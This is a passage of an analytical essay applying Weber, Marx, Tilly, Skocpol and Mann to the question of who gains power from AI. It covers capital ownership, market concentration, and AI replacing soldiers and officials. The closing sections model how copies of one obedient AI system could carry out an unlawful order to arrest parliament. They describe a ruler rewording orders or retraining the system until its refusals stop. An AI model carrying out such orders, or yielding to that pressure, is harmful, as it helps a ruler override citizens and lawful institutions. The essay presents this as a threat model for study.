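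Weber distinguished three grounds for that belief. Under traditional authority, people obey a patriarch or prince because their ancestors did. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to one extraordinary person, such as a prophet, war leader or demagogue. Legal authority rests on belief in rules, so a taxpayer obeys the tax office regardless of who works there. Real governments mix the three. When Weber calls a government legitimate, he means only that people believe it is.

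The ruler's staff also get pay and honour, and Weber called the fear of losing these the final and decisive bond between them and the ruler. That is hard to reconcile with his view elsewhere that self-interest is too weak a foundation for lasting rule. Perhaps pay is enough in ordinary times, and belief in the ruler's legitimacy matters when he is in trouble. Something like this happened in Berlin in March 1920, when rebel troops occupied the city and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, as chancellor. Senior officials refused to take his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Workers began a general strike, and Kapp fled within days, so the soldiers were plainly not enough to keep him in power. Weberians will credit the officials and Marxists the strikers, but both groups acted at once, so nobody can say which would have been enough alone.

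Maurer and Lau (2021), in *Herrschaft und Macht*, hold that for Weber, recognition by the ruled separates domination from mere violence or power. Weber's text allows rulers a little more freedom, since he noted that people may submit because they are weak and have no alternative. If a ruler and his guards share the same interests and the subjects are helpless, the ruler can stop even pretending to be legitimate in the subjects' eyes, but he still needs some basis for his authority over the guards. The guards' belief in the ruler's legitimacy can therefore matter more to a regime's survival than the public's, which is one reason replacing guards with machines would matter so much.

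Marxists reply that beliefs about who may command have economic causes. Marx said that a worker who has grown up under wage labour finds the employer's authority natural. Weber conceded part of this. When a prophet or hero dies and his followers have to turn a movement into an institution, they need incomes and careers, so they adapt to the economy they live in. Here, he wrote, the economy "leads and is not led". He did not extend this point to all of history, because a prophet's followers have sometimes abandoned the economic arrangements they grew up with.

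### Class, status and party

Marxists explain conflict over power mainly by class. In "Class, Status, Party", an essay from the same selection, Weber kept class but added status groups and parties. He warned at the outset that economic power may result from power held on other grounds.

For Weber, a class consists of people whose chances in life depend in the same way on what they can bring to a market. The basic division is between those who own property and those who don't. Someone with goods to spare can wait for a better price, while someone with only labour to sell has to sell it now to eat. This is close to Marx's idea of mute compulsion. But Weber's classes exist only where people's fate depends on a market, so slaves are not a class in his sense, since what they could get for their services does not determine their fate.

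Weber classified slaves as a status group, his term for people who share a certain degree of social honour, high or low. Privileged status groups display their honour through a style of life and guard it by controlling whom their members dine with and marry. Money helps people gain this honour but is not enough. Old families look down on a newly rich man however well he copies their manners. They accept only his descendants, and only if they have had the right education and have never earned a living in trade. Privileged groups often also reserve land, offices or the right to carry arms for themselves. Weber thought that status flourishes when the economy is stable, and that rapid technical change makes class more important.

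Finally, parties are groups that organise to influence an organisation that has rules and a staff, usually by getting their own people onto the staff. A party may represent a class, a status group, both or neither, and some parties want only the staff jobs. The essay describes people who pursue power through markets, honour and organisation, and it leaves open which of them will succeed in a given country.

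The American Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright objected that defining class by markets captures unequal chances but leaves out exploitation. Owners have better prospects than workers, and they also live partly on the workers' effort, which is why the two sides keep fighting over the speed of the assembly line after they have agreed on the wage. This is a fair criticism of Weber's concept of class, though Weber did see the struggle inside the factory and treated it as a matter of authority. The difference is clearer with slavery. To a Marxist, masters and slaves are the textbook example of two classes, because one lives on the other's labour. Weber did not count slaves as a class, because law and force, not the market, determine their position.

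Weber wavers on whether market power amounts to domination. Under the definitions given earlier, a bank that dictates terms to weaker ones has power over them but does not yet dominate them. In another part of *Economy and Society*, which the sociologist Anna Schwarz quotes in a set of lecture slides, Weber uses the term more broadly and names two opposite types of domination. One arises from a constellation of interests, above all from a monopoly. The other rests on authority, a right to obedience that holds regardless of anyone's interests. The book came out after his death from manuscripts of different dates, and the narrower usage is the later one.

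Weber denied that all authority is really market power, and military rank is a good counterexample. A captain obeys a colonel because the colonel outranks him, and a better offer from another colonel would not change that. A borrower, by contrast, accepts a big bank's terms because refusing would cost more, and is free of the bank as soon as another lender appears. Weber was nevertheless as critical of market power as a Marxist might be, remarking that dependence on a monopolist can be harder to bear than official authority because no rules limit what the monopolist may ask.

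### Tilly: war, taxes and protection

Weber described how princes prevailed over their rivals but said less about what drove them. Charles Tilly, an American sociologist and historian, thought it was war. His 1985 essay *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* compared the founders of European states with racketeers. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection against it. Tilly argued that many governments have run protection rackets by that standard, because they often caused the wars from which they protected their subjects.

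The argument works as a loop. A ruler who wants to defeat his neighbours needs money for troops. To collect taxes he needs officials, but they cannot collect much while local lords have their own armies, so he disarms the lords. With fewer rivals at home he can raise more money, which lets him fight a bigger war. Treasuries, courts and police developed in the process, though hardly anyone had set out to build a modern state. Merchants had reasons to cooperate as well as to complain. If their own ruler protected their ships more cheaply than foreign rulers protected their competitors, they could keep the difference as profit.

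Marxists answer that armies have to be paid for, so the people with money have the upper hand. The history of the Spanish army partly supports this. Philip II stopped payments to his bankers in 1575. The following year his unpaid soldiers in the Netherlands mutinied and sacked Antwerp, the leading commercial city of northern Europe, killing thousands. The provinces then united to get rid of the Spanish troops. Spain's power in the Netherlands had depended on credit. But Antwerp's merchants were much worse off near an unpaid army than near a paid one. Weber noted that a war leader's followers can live on plunder, confiscation and worthless money forced on the population. He considered this exceptional, and a country that has lost its harvest and its merchants cannot support such an army for long.

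Tilly accepted that money matters and built it into his later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which asks why European states took such different forms. His answer is that rulers used what was at hand:

- In coercion-intensive regions, such as Russia and Brandenburg, there were few cities and little capital to borrow. Rulers took soldiers and supplies from the population directly, and they needed large administrations to do it.
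- In capital-intensive regions, such as Genoa and the Dutch Republic, rulers made deals with merchants and hired their forces. They looked after the merchants' interests and did without much of an administration.
- France and England came to combine the two in what Tilly called capitalised coercion. From the seventeenth century onwards their kind of state won more wars, and others had to imitate it.

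The Dutch path fits the Marxist account well. Dutch merchants were so secure that they kept trading with Spain while their republic was fighting it. Russia is harder for a Marxist to explain, because rulers who needed an army helped to create the relations of production there. The tsars gave land to men who served them as cavalry, and the law code of 1649 tied the peasants to that land so that the cavalrymen could live off their labour.

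Perry Anderson, a British Marxist historian, had offered another reading in *Lineages of the Absolutist State* (1974). He saw the absolute monarchies as instruments of the landed nobility, which in the east needed a strong state to hold down the serfs. War also had an economic cause in his account, because conquest was about the quickest way for feudal lords to increase their incomes. His account explains why nobles who lost their private armies were so ready to serve as officers in the king's. It is less convincing about the many nobles who rebelled first. Anderson can say that the state served the class against the wishes of some of its members, but then neither obedience nor rebellion by nobles would count against his theory. But he improves on Tilly by asking why rulers fought so much.

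### Skocpol: officials with aims of their own

Tilly explained rulers' actions by the pressures of war. Theda Skocpol was more interested in what rulers and officials can do against the wishes of the owning class, an ability usually called state autonomy. *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), her study of France, Russia and China, treats the state as a set of administrative, police and military organisations under a common executive. These organisations depend on the same surplus as the landlords and compete with them for it. They also have to keep up with other states, which gives officials a reason to attack the landlords' privileges.

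Alexander II of Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War, although most landowners opposed it. The French monarchy, deep in debt after helping the American rebels, asked an assembly of notables in 1787 to accept a tax on all land, but they refused. Two years later the crown had to convene the Estates-General, and the revolution that followed ruined both the crown and many of the notables. Skocpol argued that revolutions in France, Russia and China each left behind a larger and more centralised state than the one they destroyed.

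Marxists can use much of this argument, and Skocpol took her analysis of landlords and peasants largely from Marx. The old regimes came under strain because their rivals had more productive economies, which makes production an early cause of the crisis. In France, property owners did block the state. This leaves a more modest claim, that officials can sometimes override owners, particularly when a foreign enemy threatens the country.

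Whether they succeed depends partly on the means of administration. Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold made this point in a 1982 article on two New Deal agencies that came out of the same class structure. The National Recovery Administration had to regulate American industry with almost no experienced officials. It let businessmen draw up most of the rules, and the scheme soon became bogged down in their disputes. The Agricultural Adjustment Administration had a capable staff of economists and statisticians who had worked on farm policy for years. It paid farmers to produce less, and prices rose.

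The farm programme also shows the limits of the argument. Cotton planters took the payments and evicted many of the tenants whose land now lay idle. In 1935 the agency dismissed some of its lawyers who had tried to protect the tenants. The agency was competent enough to raise farm prices, but it failed to oppose the southern landowners, or its head did not wish to.

### Mann: four sources and no permanent winner

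In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four kinds of power, ideological, economic, military and political, rather than looking for a single basis. Ideological power comes from control over the beliefs and rituals by which people make sense of their lives. Economic power comes from organising production and exchange. Military power is organised physical violence, and political power is the central regulation of a territory. Each has its own kind of organisation and its own reach. An army can terrorise people over a much wider area than it can govern, and religions and trade routes can cross borders that limit a state's power to tax.

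Weber normally kept force and administration together in the state. Mann separated them because most states in history never had a monopoly of organised force, and many did not claim one. Medieval kings relied on other people's soldiers to fight their wars. Nomadic armies conquered large territories before they had much of a state to rule them with. Force and administration can still be in different hands today. The Thai army removed an elected government in 2014, and Japan's government taxes and polices a rich country while relying on American forces for much of its defence. If Mann is right, the government in the puzzle about the AI company is two parties, ministers and generals, and the company could side with one against the other.

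Mann also separated two things that people mean by a strong state. Despotic power is what rulers can do without consulting anyone. Infrastructural power is the ability to get decisions carried out throughout the country. A Chinese emperor could have a courtier beheaded on a whim but had few officials in any village. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot do that, but their government records what nearly everybody earns and deducts tax before they are paid. Mann thought the state's independence came from this central position in a territory, which neither a class nor a church could copy.

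He denies on historical grounds that any source of power always comes first. New forms of power tend to grow in gaps that the established powers do not control, and nobody can predict where the next gap will be. Roman roads and towns served the legions and the tax system, and Christian missionaries then used them to build a church that outlived the western empire. Later, merchants and manufacturers used the peace and law that kings had established for other purposes.

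Many Marxists consider this a list rather than a theory. Robert Brenner, an American Marxist historian, shared Wood's view that a feudal lord's rent depended on his own armed men, since the peasants had land and would not otherwise have paid. If so, the lord's armed men were part of his property, and calling them a separate source of power treats one relationship as two. Mann could accept the description and still ask what happened when kings and landlords no longer commanded the same men. A more damaging complaint is that if any source may lead, the theory gives little basis for predicting which will lead next. Mann did at least commit himself about the past, judging in his second volume (1993) that economic and military power did most to shape Western societies in the eighteenth century, and economic and political power by the early twentieth. Economic power is in both pairs, so a Marxist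 who rejects Mann's theory could still be fairly content with his account of these periods.

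## What owning AI gives its owners

Mann's theory leaves open who will gain most from AI, but Marxist theory points to its owners. If power rests on owning the means of production, and AI becomes the most important of them, its owners should gain power over everyone who needs what it produces. How much they gain depends largely on whether AI can do without workers and whether its owners have to compete with one another.

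### Marx's automatic factory

In February 1858 Marx wrote, but never published, notes about machinery that runs almost by itself. The passage is now known as *The Fragment on Machines*, a title that *Marx against Marx* traces to a 1964 Italian translation.

A craftsman with a hand tool supplies the skill himself, and Marx thought the tool made him independent. In an automatic factory the skill is built into the machine, and the worker watches it and keeps it from stopping. He doesn't understand the science that makes it run and experiences that science only as a power belonging to his employer. Marx concluded that the knowledge society has built up becomes a property of capital, and that capitalists get it free of charge.

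He also explained how the skill gets into the machine. Most machines came from employers dividing a craft into simpler and simpler motions until a mechanism could perform them, not from inventors applying the laws of physics. AI developers do something similar when they train models on the text, code and pictures that people have produced, except that nobody has to divide up the work first.

Marx argued that machinery makes workers dependent only because they work for wages and someone else owns it. He thought it would be just as useful if it stopped being capital. On this view, ownership matters more as machines improve, because more of the skill is in the machines and less in the people hired to tend them.

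Marx then argued that the same development would destroy capitalism. Capitalism keeps reducing the labour time that production needs, yet labour time remains its measure of wealth. Once wealth depends mainly on science, he wrote, "production based on exchange value breaks down". He expected the workers to take over and everyone to have time for art and study. He called the shared knowledge behind this development the "general intellect", an English phrase which, according to *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, echoed a British campaign for mass education in the 1820s.

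The owners would not obviously lose control at that point. A factory that hardly needs workers is still valuable to anyone who can keep other people out of it, even if labour time is a poor measure of its output. Marx was relying on the workers to seize the factory, even though he had just described how little it would depend on their labour.

Marx also noted in the passage that the more an owner has invested in machinery, the more he loses when it stands idle, because it loses its usefulness without passing its value on to a product. This less famous remark is more relevant to the AI company that might switch off a country's models. The company would be paying for idle chips throughout the dispute, and chips go out of date within a few years.

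### Capital that needs fewer people

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the media scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff considered the possibility that workers might become marginal. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, explains that they disagreed with two groups on the left. They thought that one group, which stresses the hidden human work behind AI, such as labelling images, underestimated the technology. In their view, the other group, which hopes that the public can take AI over and use it to free everyone from work, paid too little attention to who was building AI and for what purpose.

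They expected AI to become something nearly every business depends on, as railways and electricity did, with a few large firms controlling it. In Justie's interview *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford describes a "slow tsunami" in which each recession or financial crisis brings more technological unemployment. He worries less about joblessness than about "a labor force without force", whose members still find some kind of work but matter little to production or profit. He compares this to primitive accumulation in reverse, with capital gradually discarding its workers.

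When the book came out, AI could do only narrow tasks, and its chapter on AGI was speculative. There is now better evidence from the software industry, but it is mixed. Anthropic kept hiring while Claude took over most of the company's coding. But a fast-growing company may hire while its customers lay people off, so this is weak evidence about the whole economy.

The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) doubts that capital can ever become independent of people, because work and language keep changing and AI companies will always need fresh data from living people. In *Vectors for Workers*, he treats an AI model as a statistical picture of how a whole society divides up its work. He calls the result "eigencapital", after the eigenvectors that data analysts use to summarise a large table of numbers. Companies sell the model's output by the token, a fragment of a word, and each answer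 performs some small task that a person might have done. In his view, the companies' income is mainly monopoly rent, which comes from controlling something others need, in this case something that other people created.

Pasquinelli's main evidence is model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train models on the output of earlier models. He takes it as a sign that the social order built on AI has begun to decline. This is unconvincing, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models keep their quality if developers add the machine output to the human data instead of replacing it. METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 than before. Even if AI depends on human data, this gives the people who supply it little power, because they cannot withdraw what they have already published.

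Weber was close to the Marxists in seeing modern technology as oriented to profit-making, which he called "one of the fundamental facts of the history of technology" (quoted in Deranty and Corbin, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and work*). Deranty and Corbin add that military and national rivalry has also driven AI in the United States since the 1980s, so its owners have never been the only people deciding what it is for.

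### Would owners dismiss everyone?

The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt thinks that private ownership makes mass unemployment unlikely. Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, builds on an argument of G. A. Cohen's that capitalism turns better technology into more goods when it could have given people more free time. She imagines a factory where 100 workers on eight-hour shifts make 2,000 pairs of shoes a day. A new robot halves the time per pair, but each robot needs one worker to finish the shoes. The owner has three choices:

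- Buy 100 robots, keep everyone on full pay for a four-hour day, and still make 2,000 pairs.
- Buy 50 robots, dismiss 50 workers, and still make 2,000 pairs.
- Buy 100 robots, keep everyone for eight hours, and make 4,000 pairs.

The owner has no reason to pay people for time off. Dismissing half the workers would save wages, but by keeping them all the owner could sell twice as many pairs at the same profit on each. A factory owned by its workers could not choose the four-hour day either, because rivals still working eight hours would undercut it. Only a law binding every producer could bring it about. Nieswandt notes that American workers are about five times as productive as in 1947, yet most still work forty hours a week or more. She attributes the eight-hour day to strikes and politics.

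The bias towards output may not depend on private property. Crooked Timber's *G.A. Cohen on the output bias* notes that Cohen later came to think markets were practically unavoidable, so the alternatives to capitalism he favoured might have the same bias.

Nieswandt's conclusion about jobs depends on a worker still being needed to finish the shoes. If a better robot does the finishing too, an owner who wants 4,000 pairs can buy 100 robots and employ no workers. In 2020, Nieswandt doubted that AI would get that far because she saw a consensus that it would remain limited to narrow and highly repetitive tasks. That consensus is now outdated, because there are models that write most of a company's code.

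She also argues that if robots did everything, the owners would have no paying customers except one another, and that if they financed a basic income for everyone else, they would only get their own money back when people bought shoes from them. This is correct, but it gives them no reason to hire anyone. They could stop making cheap shoes and make rockets, or more chips, for one another.

### A profit rate without wages

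Full automation also creates a puzzle for Marx's theory of value. In this theory, a good's value is the labour time society needs to produce it. A machine gradually passes its own value on to its products. Only workers add new value, and they add more than they receive in wages. The difference is surplus value, the source of all profit. If *c* is what the owner spends on machines and materials, *v* is wages and *s* is surplus value, the profit rate is *s*/(*c* + *v*).

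A firm that spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and gets a surplus of 20, has a profit rate of 20/100, or 20%. Suppose it automates and now spends 98 and 2. If workers still produce as much surplus as they get in wages, the surplus is 2 and the profit rate falls to 2%. Even if they worked for nothing, the rate could not rise above 4/98, or about 4%, because they add a value of only 4. With no workers there is no surplus. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel called this the absolute inner limit of capitalism. Pasquinelli, who quotes him, expects a cycle rather than a steady fall, because firms that automate may later hire people for new kinds of work.

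The owner of a fully automatic factory would almost certainly make a profit. Suppose 100 robots can build 120 new ones in a year, without human labour, before they wear out. The owner ends the year with 20 more robots than he started with, a profit of 20%. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made essentially this point in 1898. Marxists can respond in several ways.

One option is to count AI as labour. Dyer-Witheford told Justie that AI research raises the possibility that Marx's border between living labour and machines, which he called "dead" labour, will collapse. If the 20 that the firm spent on wages now pays for running an AI model, and the model produces a surplus of 20, the profit rate is 20% again. But then Marxists have to explain why a model creates value and a steam engine does not. They could answer that a person can turn to almost any task, and so could an AGI. But a worker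 also sells her labour to live, which no model does. Even if counting AI as labour saves the theory, it no longer includes the people the model replaced.

Another response is that firms share the surplus. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx argued that competition tends to equalise profit rates, because investors move their money to wherever it earns most. The two firms above produce surpluses of 20 and 2, a total of 22 on a combined capital of 200, so at an equal rate each earns 11%. The automated firm gets 11, although its own workers produced only 2. This could explain how an AI company grows rich with few employees, but only while other firms still employ many, because if both firms automate, each earns 2%.

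The American economist John Roemer gave up the theory of value. In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), he defined a group as exploited, roughly, if leaving the economy with an equal share of its productive property would make the group's members better off and the people left behind worse off. Suppose one person owns ten robots, each of which can support one person comfortably, and nine others live on his handouts. If the nine left with nine robots, they would be better off, and he would be worse off with one. Roemer's definition therefore counts them as exploited even though they do no work.

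Erik Olin Wright, who criticised Weber's concept of class on similar grounds, thought that an exploiter must also live on other people's effort and therefore need them. An owner who merely shuts people out would lose nothing if they disappeared. Wright's distinction seems right, and it makes the nine people's position look worse than Roemer's term suggests.

None of this seriously weakens the Marxist account of power. An owner has power over people if they need what he has and cannot easily get it elsewhere. He can charge them for it whether or not anyone's labour went into it.

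### How much of a country's income owners could get

Most economists study what fraction of total income goes to the owners of capital, without using the labour theory of value. This fraction, called the capital share, depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use about 2% more capital per worker.

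A standard formula assumes that this elasticity, σ, stays constant. Let *k* be capital per worker, measured so that it starts at 1, and give capital a weight of 0.3. If workers and owners are each paid what an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output, then

capital share = 0.3*k*^ρ / (0.3*k*^ρ + 0.7), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At the start the share is 30%, whatever the elasticity. Now let capital per worker rise to 100. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and *k*^ρ is 10, so the share is 3/3.7, or about 81%. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and *k*^ρ is 0.01, so the share is 0.003/0.703, or about 0.4%. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves it at 30%. The same model also gives wages and the owners' total income:

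| Elasticity | Capital share after the rise | Wage per worker | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 3.7 times as high | 37 times as high |
| 1 | 30% | 4 times as high | 4 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 2 times as high | one-fiftieth as high |

If capital grows a hundredfold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the owners become far poorer, because there are too few people to work with the capital. Nieswandt's shoe robots are an extreme case, since another robot is useless without another worker. With an elasticity of 2, workers become almost four times as rich while their share of income falls from 70% to 19%. They could buy much more than before and still lose power, because some things, such as competing in an election campaign or buying chips when supply is limited, depend on having more money than other people.

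Past evidence suggests the elasticity is probably below 1. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) estimated it at about 1.25 by comparing countries where machinery had become cheaper at different speeds. But *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) found 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 3,000 published estimates, which averaged 0.9. After adjusting for journals' preference for some results over others and for weaknesses of method, the corrected estimate was about 0.3.

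If the future resembled the past, accumulating capital would reduce the owners' share, but these studies measured what happened when firms bought looms, lorries and computers, which all needed people to run them. AGI would be a different kind of capital because it could do a person's whole job. No employer would then pay the person more than the model costs to run, and wages in that job could fall even as output grows. The historical estimates are therefore good evidence against expecting an 81% capital share from recent AI, but weak evidence about AGI.

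### Wealth after AGI

The capital share alone does not show who has power. If every citizen owned an equal part of the capital, a capital share of 81% would give nobody more power than anyone else. Trends in ownership therefore matter as much as the elasticity.

The AI researcher Rudolf Laine expects existing wealth to matter more after AGI. In *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* (2024), he argued that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. A rich person who wants to hire a great scientist may be unable to tell which applicants are good, and the best may not want the job. AI that can do the work would remove both obstacles, because the buyer could test a model and then run as many copies as they could afford. Meanwhile, people without wealth would lose their usual way of getting ahead by being good at something. Laine feared that the social hierarchy at the time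 of AGI would become more or less permanent.

Laine's argument concerns convertibility, one of the tests of primacy set out earlier. With AI, the same amount of money would get more done. This only partly supports the Marxists, because governments have money too. A finance ministry that can tax the AI companies could buy the same models, and it would no longer have to compete with banks for clever graduates.

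Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for spreading the gains from AI by how much control over capital each gives ordinary people. Charity from the owners gives none. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, gives very little, since people can influence the companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. If a state fund owns the shares, the government can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Citizens who own shares themselves can vote without relying on the government. Citizens would have the most control if each owned particular machines and had a switch that could turn them off.

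Trammell and Ho admit that the last idea sounds cartoonish and could be dangerous if done badly. They use it to show what the other schemes lack. People who live on a basic income depend on those who pay it, whereas people who can stop the machines have something like the power to strike. That power is ownership in Cohen's sense of effective power, while the other schemes work only as long as courts and governments enforce them.

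Trammell and Ho also give the opposing case. Rich countries already support many people whose work employers do not value highly, including the old and the disabled, and these transfers need not stop. Citizens who wanted more security could save part of their basic income and buy shares themselves. They reply that many people might save too little, because they are used to being able to live by working. Buying shares also protects others, since if a few people owned fleets of drones that could build more drones, everyone else would be in danger. On a Marxist view, this danger matters more than the size of the monthly payment.

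### How few owners there are

Nothing in today's market is as extreme as a whole country depending on a single company, but John Bellamy Foster, editor of the socialist magazine Monthly Review, thinks the market is heading that way. His essay, reprinted in Janata Weekly as *The Fetishism of AI*, reports that the combined capital investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose from $150 billion in 2022 to $360 billion in 2025, with $650 billion planned for 2026. Twenty-one other large American companies, including ExxonMobil, Walmart and the biggest carmakers and railways, planned a combined $180 billion. After the first quarter of 2026, the four technology companies' plans for the year totalled $725 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

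Private investment in AI is also concentrated in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* cites Stanford figures that put it at $285.9 billion there in 2025, out of $344.7 billion worldwide. That is more than 23 times the Chinese figure, although these figures exclude Chinese state spending.

Foster quotes an S&P Global estimate that data centres and related equipment accounted for 80% of the growth in American private demand in the first half of 2025. This changes Block's argument about why governments heed owners. If growth depends on the spending plans of four companies, both their managers and the president can see what a cut would do. The companies then have a stronger veto than ordinary investors, but the government can tell who is using it.

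The market for the models themselves is also concentrated, but less settled. Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its figures need some caution. American competition authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares, and they consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. These three shares alone give 2,770. But Menlo estimated that two years earlier OpenAI had half the market and Anthropic 12%, so an owner can lose the lead quickly and is less secure than a score of 2,770 implies.

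Falling prices are further evidence of this. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025), the cost of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Customers can also turn to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these had been about three months behind the best closed models on average. If a company switched off its model, its customers might therefore have a slightly worse replacement running within days or weeks. They would then be like Weber's borrower with a second lender to go to. But they would still depend on the far smaller number of firms that supply the chips open models run on.

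Some writers think that the largest technology companies have left capitalism behind. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argued in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that these companies live on rent from businesses that can reach customers only through their platforms, as lords lived on rent from peasants. The French economist Cédric Durand had made a related argument in *Technoféodalisme* (2020), stressing that the companies gain more by controlling data and users than by producing things. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, replied in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that they behave as capitalists do, investing enormous sums in producing services and competing fiercely with one another. AI supports Morozov so far, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment for fear of falling behind their rivals, and feudal lords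 did not invest in this way. Wood's account of feudalism suggests another difference, since lords had their own armed men, while an AI company must go to the state's courts if its customers refuse to pay.

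## What AI does to armies and administrations

A feudal lord's armed men protected his rents only as long as they stayed on his side, and every ruler since has depended on others in the same way. Soldiers can refuse an order, desert or join the opposition, and police and clerks can do much the same. Weber thought a ruler needed his guards' belief in him more than his subjects', so he would have expected this dependence to limit anyone whose power rests on force. AI may remove the limit, because software that carries out orders does not have to be paid or persuaded. Organised force would then be a firmer basis of power than it has ever been.

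### How much refusal has mattered

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. It counts a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when individual soldiers deserted. When the government had used violence against a campaign, defections multiplied the campaign's odds of success, relative to failure, by about 4.4. The multiplier was about 46 for mainly nonviolent campaigns, which would turn even odds into 46 to 1. The effect was not statistically significant for armed campaigns.

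The figure of 46 comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true figure could be very different. Stephan and Chenoweth give a more modest estimate in their later book. They found that defections raise the probability of success by 60%, according to the E-International Relations review *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

Neither figure shows that defections caused the campaigns to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign once, at its peak, and they warn that this design cannot establish causes. Soldiers may leave because the government already seems likely to fall. Defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Some of the others may have won because civil servants stopped cooperating, which the study did not measure.

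In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) examined what happens when a dictator's police have failed and he needs the army. They found 40 such crises between 1946 and 2014, all involving mostly peaceful protests of at least 1,000 people. The army attacked the protesters in 19 cases, withdrew its support from the dictator in 15 and staged a coup in six. The dictator was always gone within a year of a coup, and he was gone in 13 of the 15 cases where the army withdrew its support.

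But the ruler also fell in 12 of the 19 cases where the army attacked. This suggests that obedient soldiers are not enough to keep a ruler in power, though in some of these cases the obedience did not last. In Venezuela in 1958, parts of the army cracked down on an uprising, others mutinied, and the president fled, whereas an army of machines might have continued the crackdown.

Dictators try to prevent such defections, and political scientists call their methods coup-proofing. One method is to set up a second force, such as a presidential guard, to watch or counterbalance the army. Of the 28 dictators in the study who did this, only 12 had an army that defended them. Another method is to fill important posts with men from the ruler's own sect, region or family, as the Assads did in Syria. Armies selected this way attacked the protesters in 11 of 17 cases, compared with 8 of the other 23.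 Loyal software would take this method much further, because a small sect can supply only so many officers, and even they may desert a ruler they expect to fall.

A second force is more useful against coups than against crowds. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against a ruler who has such a force, mainly because some soldiers then have a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, can expect the new rulers to disband them.

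According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, creating a new armed force to rival the army makes a coup attempt more likely in the following year. However, De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create these forces because they already expect a coup. An armed rival to the army also makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

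### Twenty commanders

Suppose an unlawful order, such as arresting the members of parliament, needs 20 commanders to carry it out, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If copies of one AI system replace the commanders, and that system is 90% likely to obey, the copies all obey or all refuse together, so the chance is 90%.

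On average 18 units obey in both cases. The copies help the ruler only because his plan fails if a single unit refuses. If he can manage without a few of them, the comparison changes:

| Units the ruler needs | Chance with 20 independent commanders | Chance with 20 copies of one system |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 18 | 68% | 90% |
| 15 | 99% | 90% |

A ruler who needs only 15 units is slightly better off with people, because it would take six separate refusals to stop him.

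Real commanders do not decide independently. Singh's *Seizing power* studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and treated them as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. Officers therefore watch one another, and one general's refusal can persuade the rest to refuse too.

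An officer's refusal to obey an order may not stop it from being carried out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the demonstrators in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and the army still went into the city.

Suppose instead that four times out of five the government looks secure and each commander is 99% likely to obey, and the fifth time it looks doomed and each is only 54% likely to obey. Each commander's average chance of obeying is still 90%, but all 20 now obey about 65% of the time. Replacing them with copies of one system raises the ruler's chances from 65% to 90%, a much smaller gain than in the first calculation.

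Almost three-quarters of that gain comes when the government looks doomed, which is when dictators have usually fallen. At least one human commander would then almost certainly disobey, while a system whose obedience doesn't depend on who is winning would still be 90% likely to obey.

The system's 90% is also unlikely to stay at 90%. If the ruler controls the system, he can try the order on a copy in private, reword it if the copy refuses, and have engineers retrain the system if rewording fails. If he sounded out 20 generals this way, one of them might warn parliament. However, copies of the system in different places receive different information, so they may not all respond the same way.

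### Weapons that choose their own targets

No army is close to running on copies of one system. The war in Ukraine has made drones one of the main weapons at the front, but human pilots steer most of them. Some carry software that steers them for the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack.

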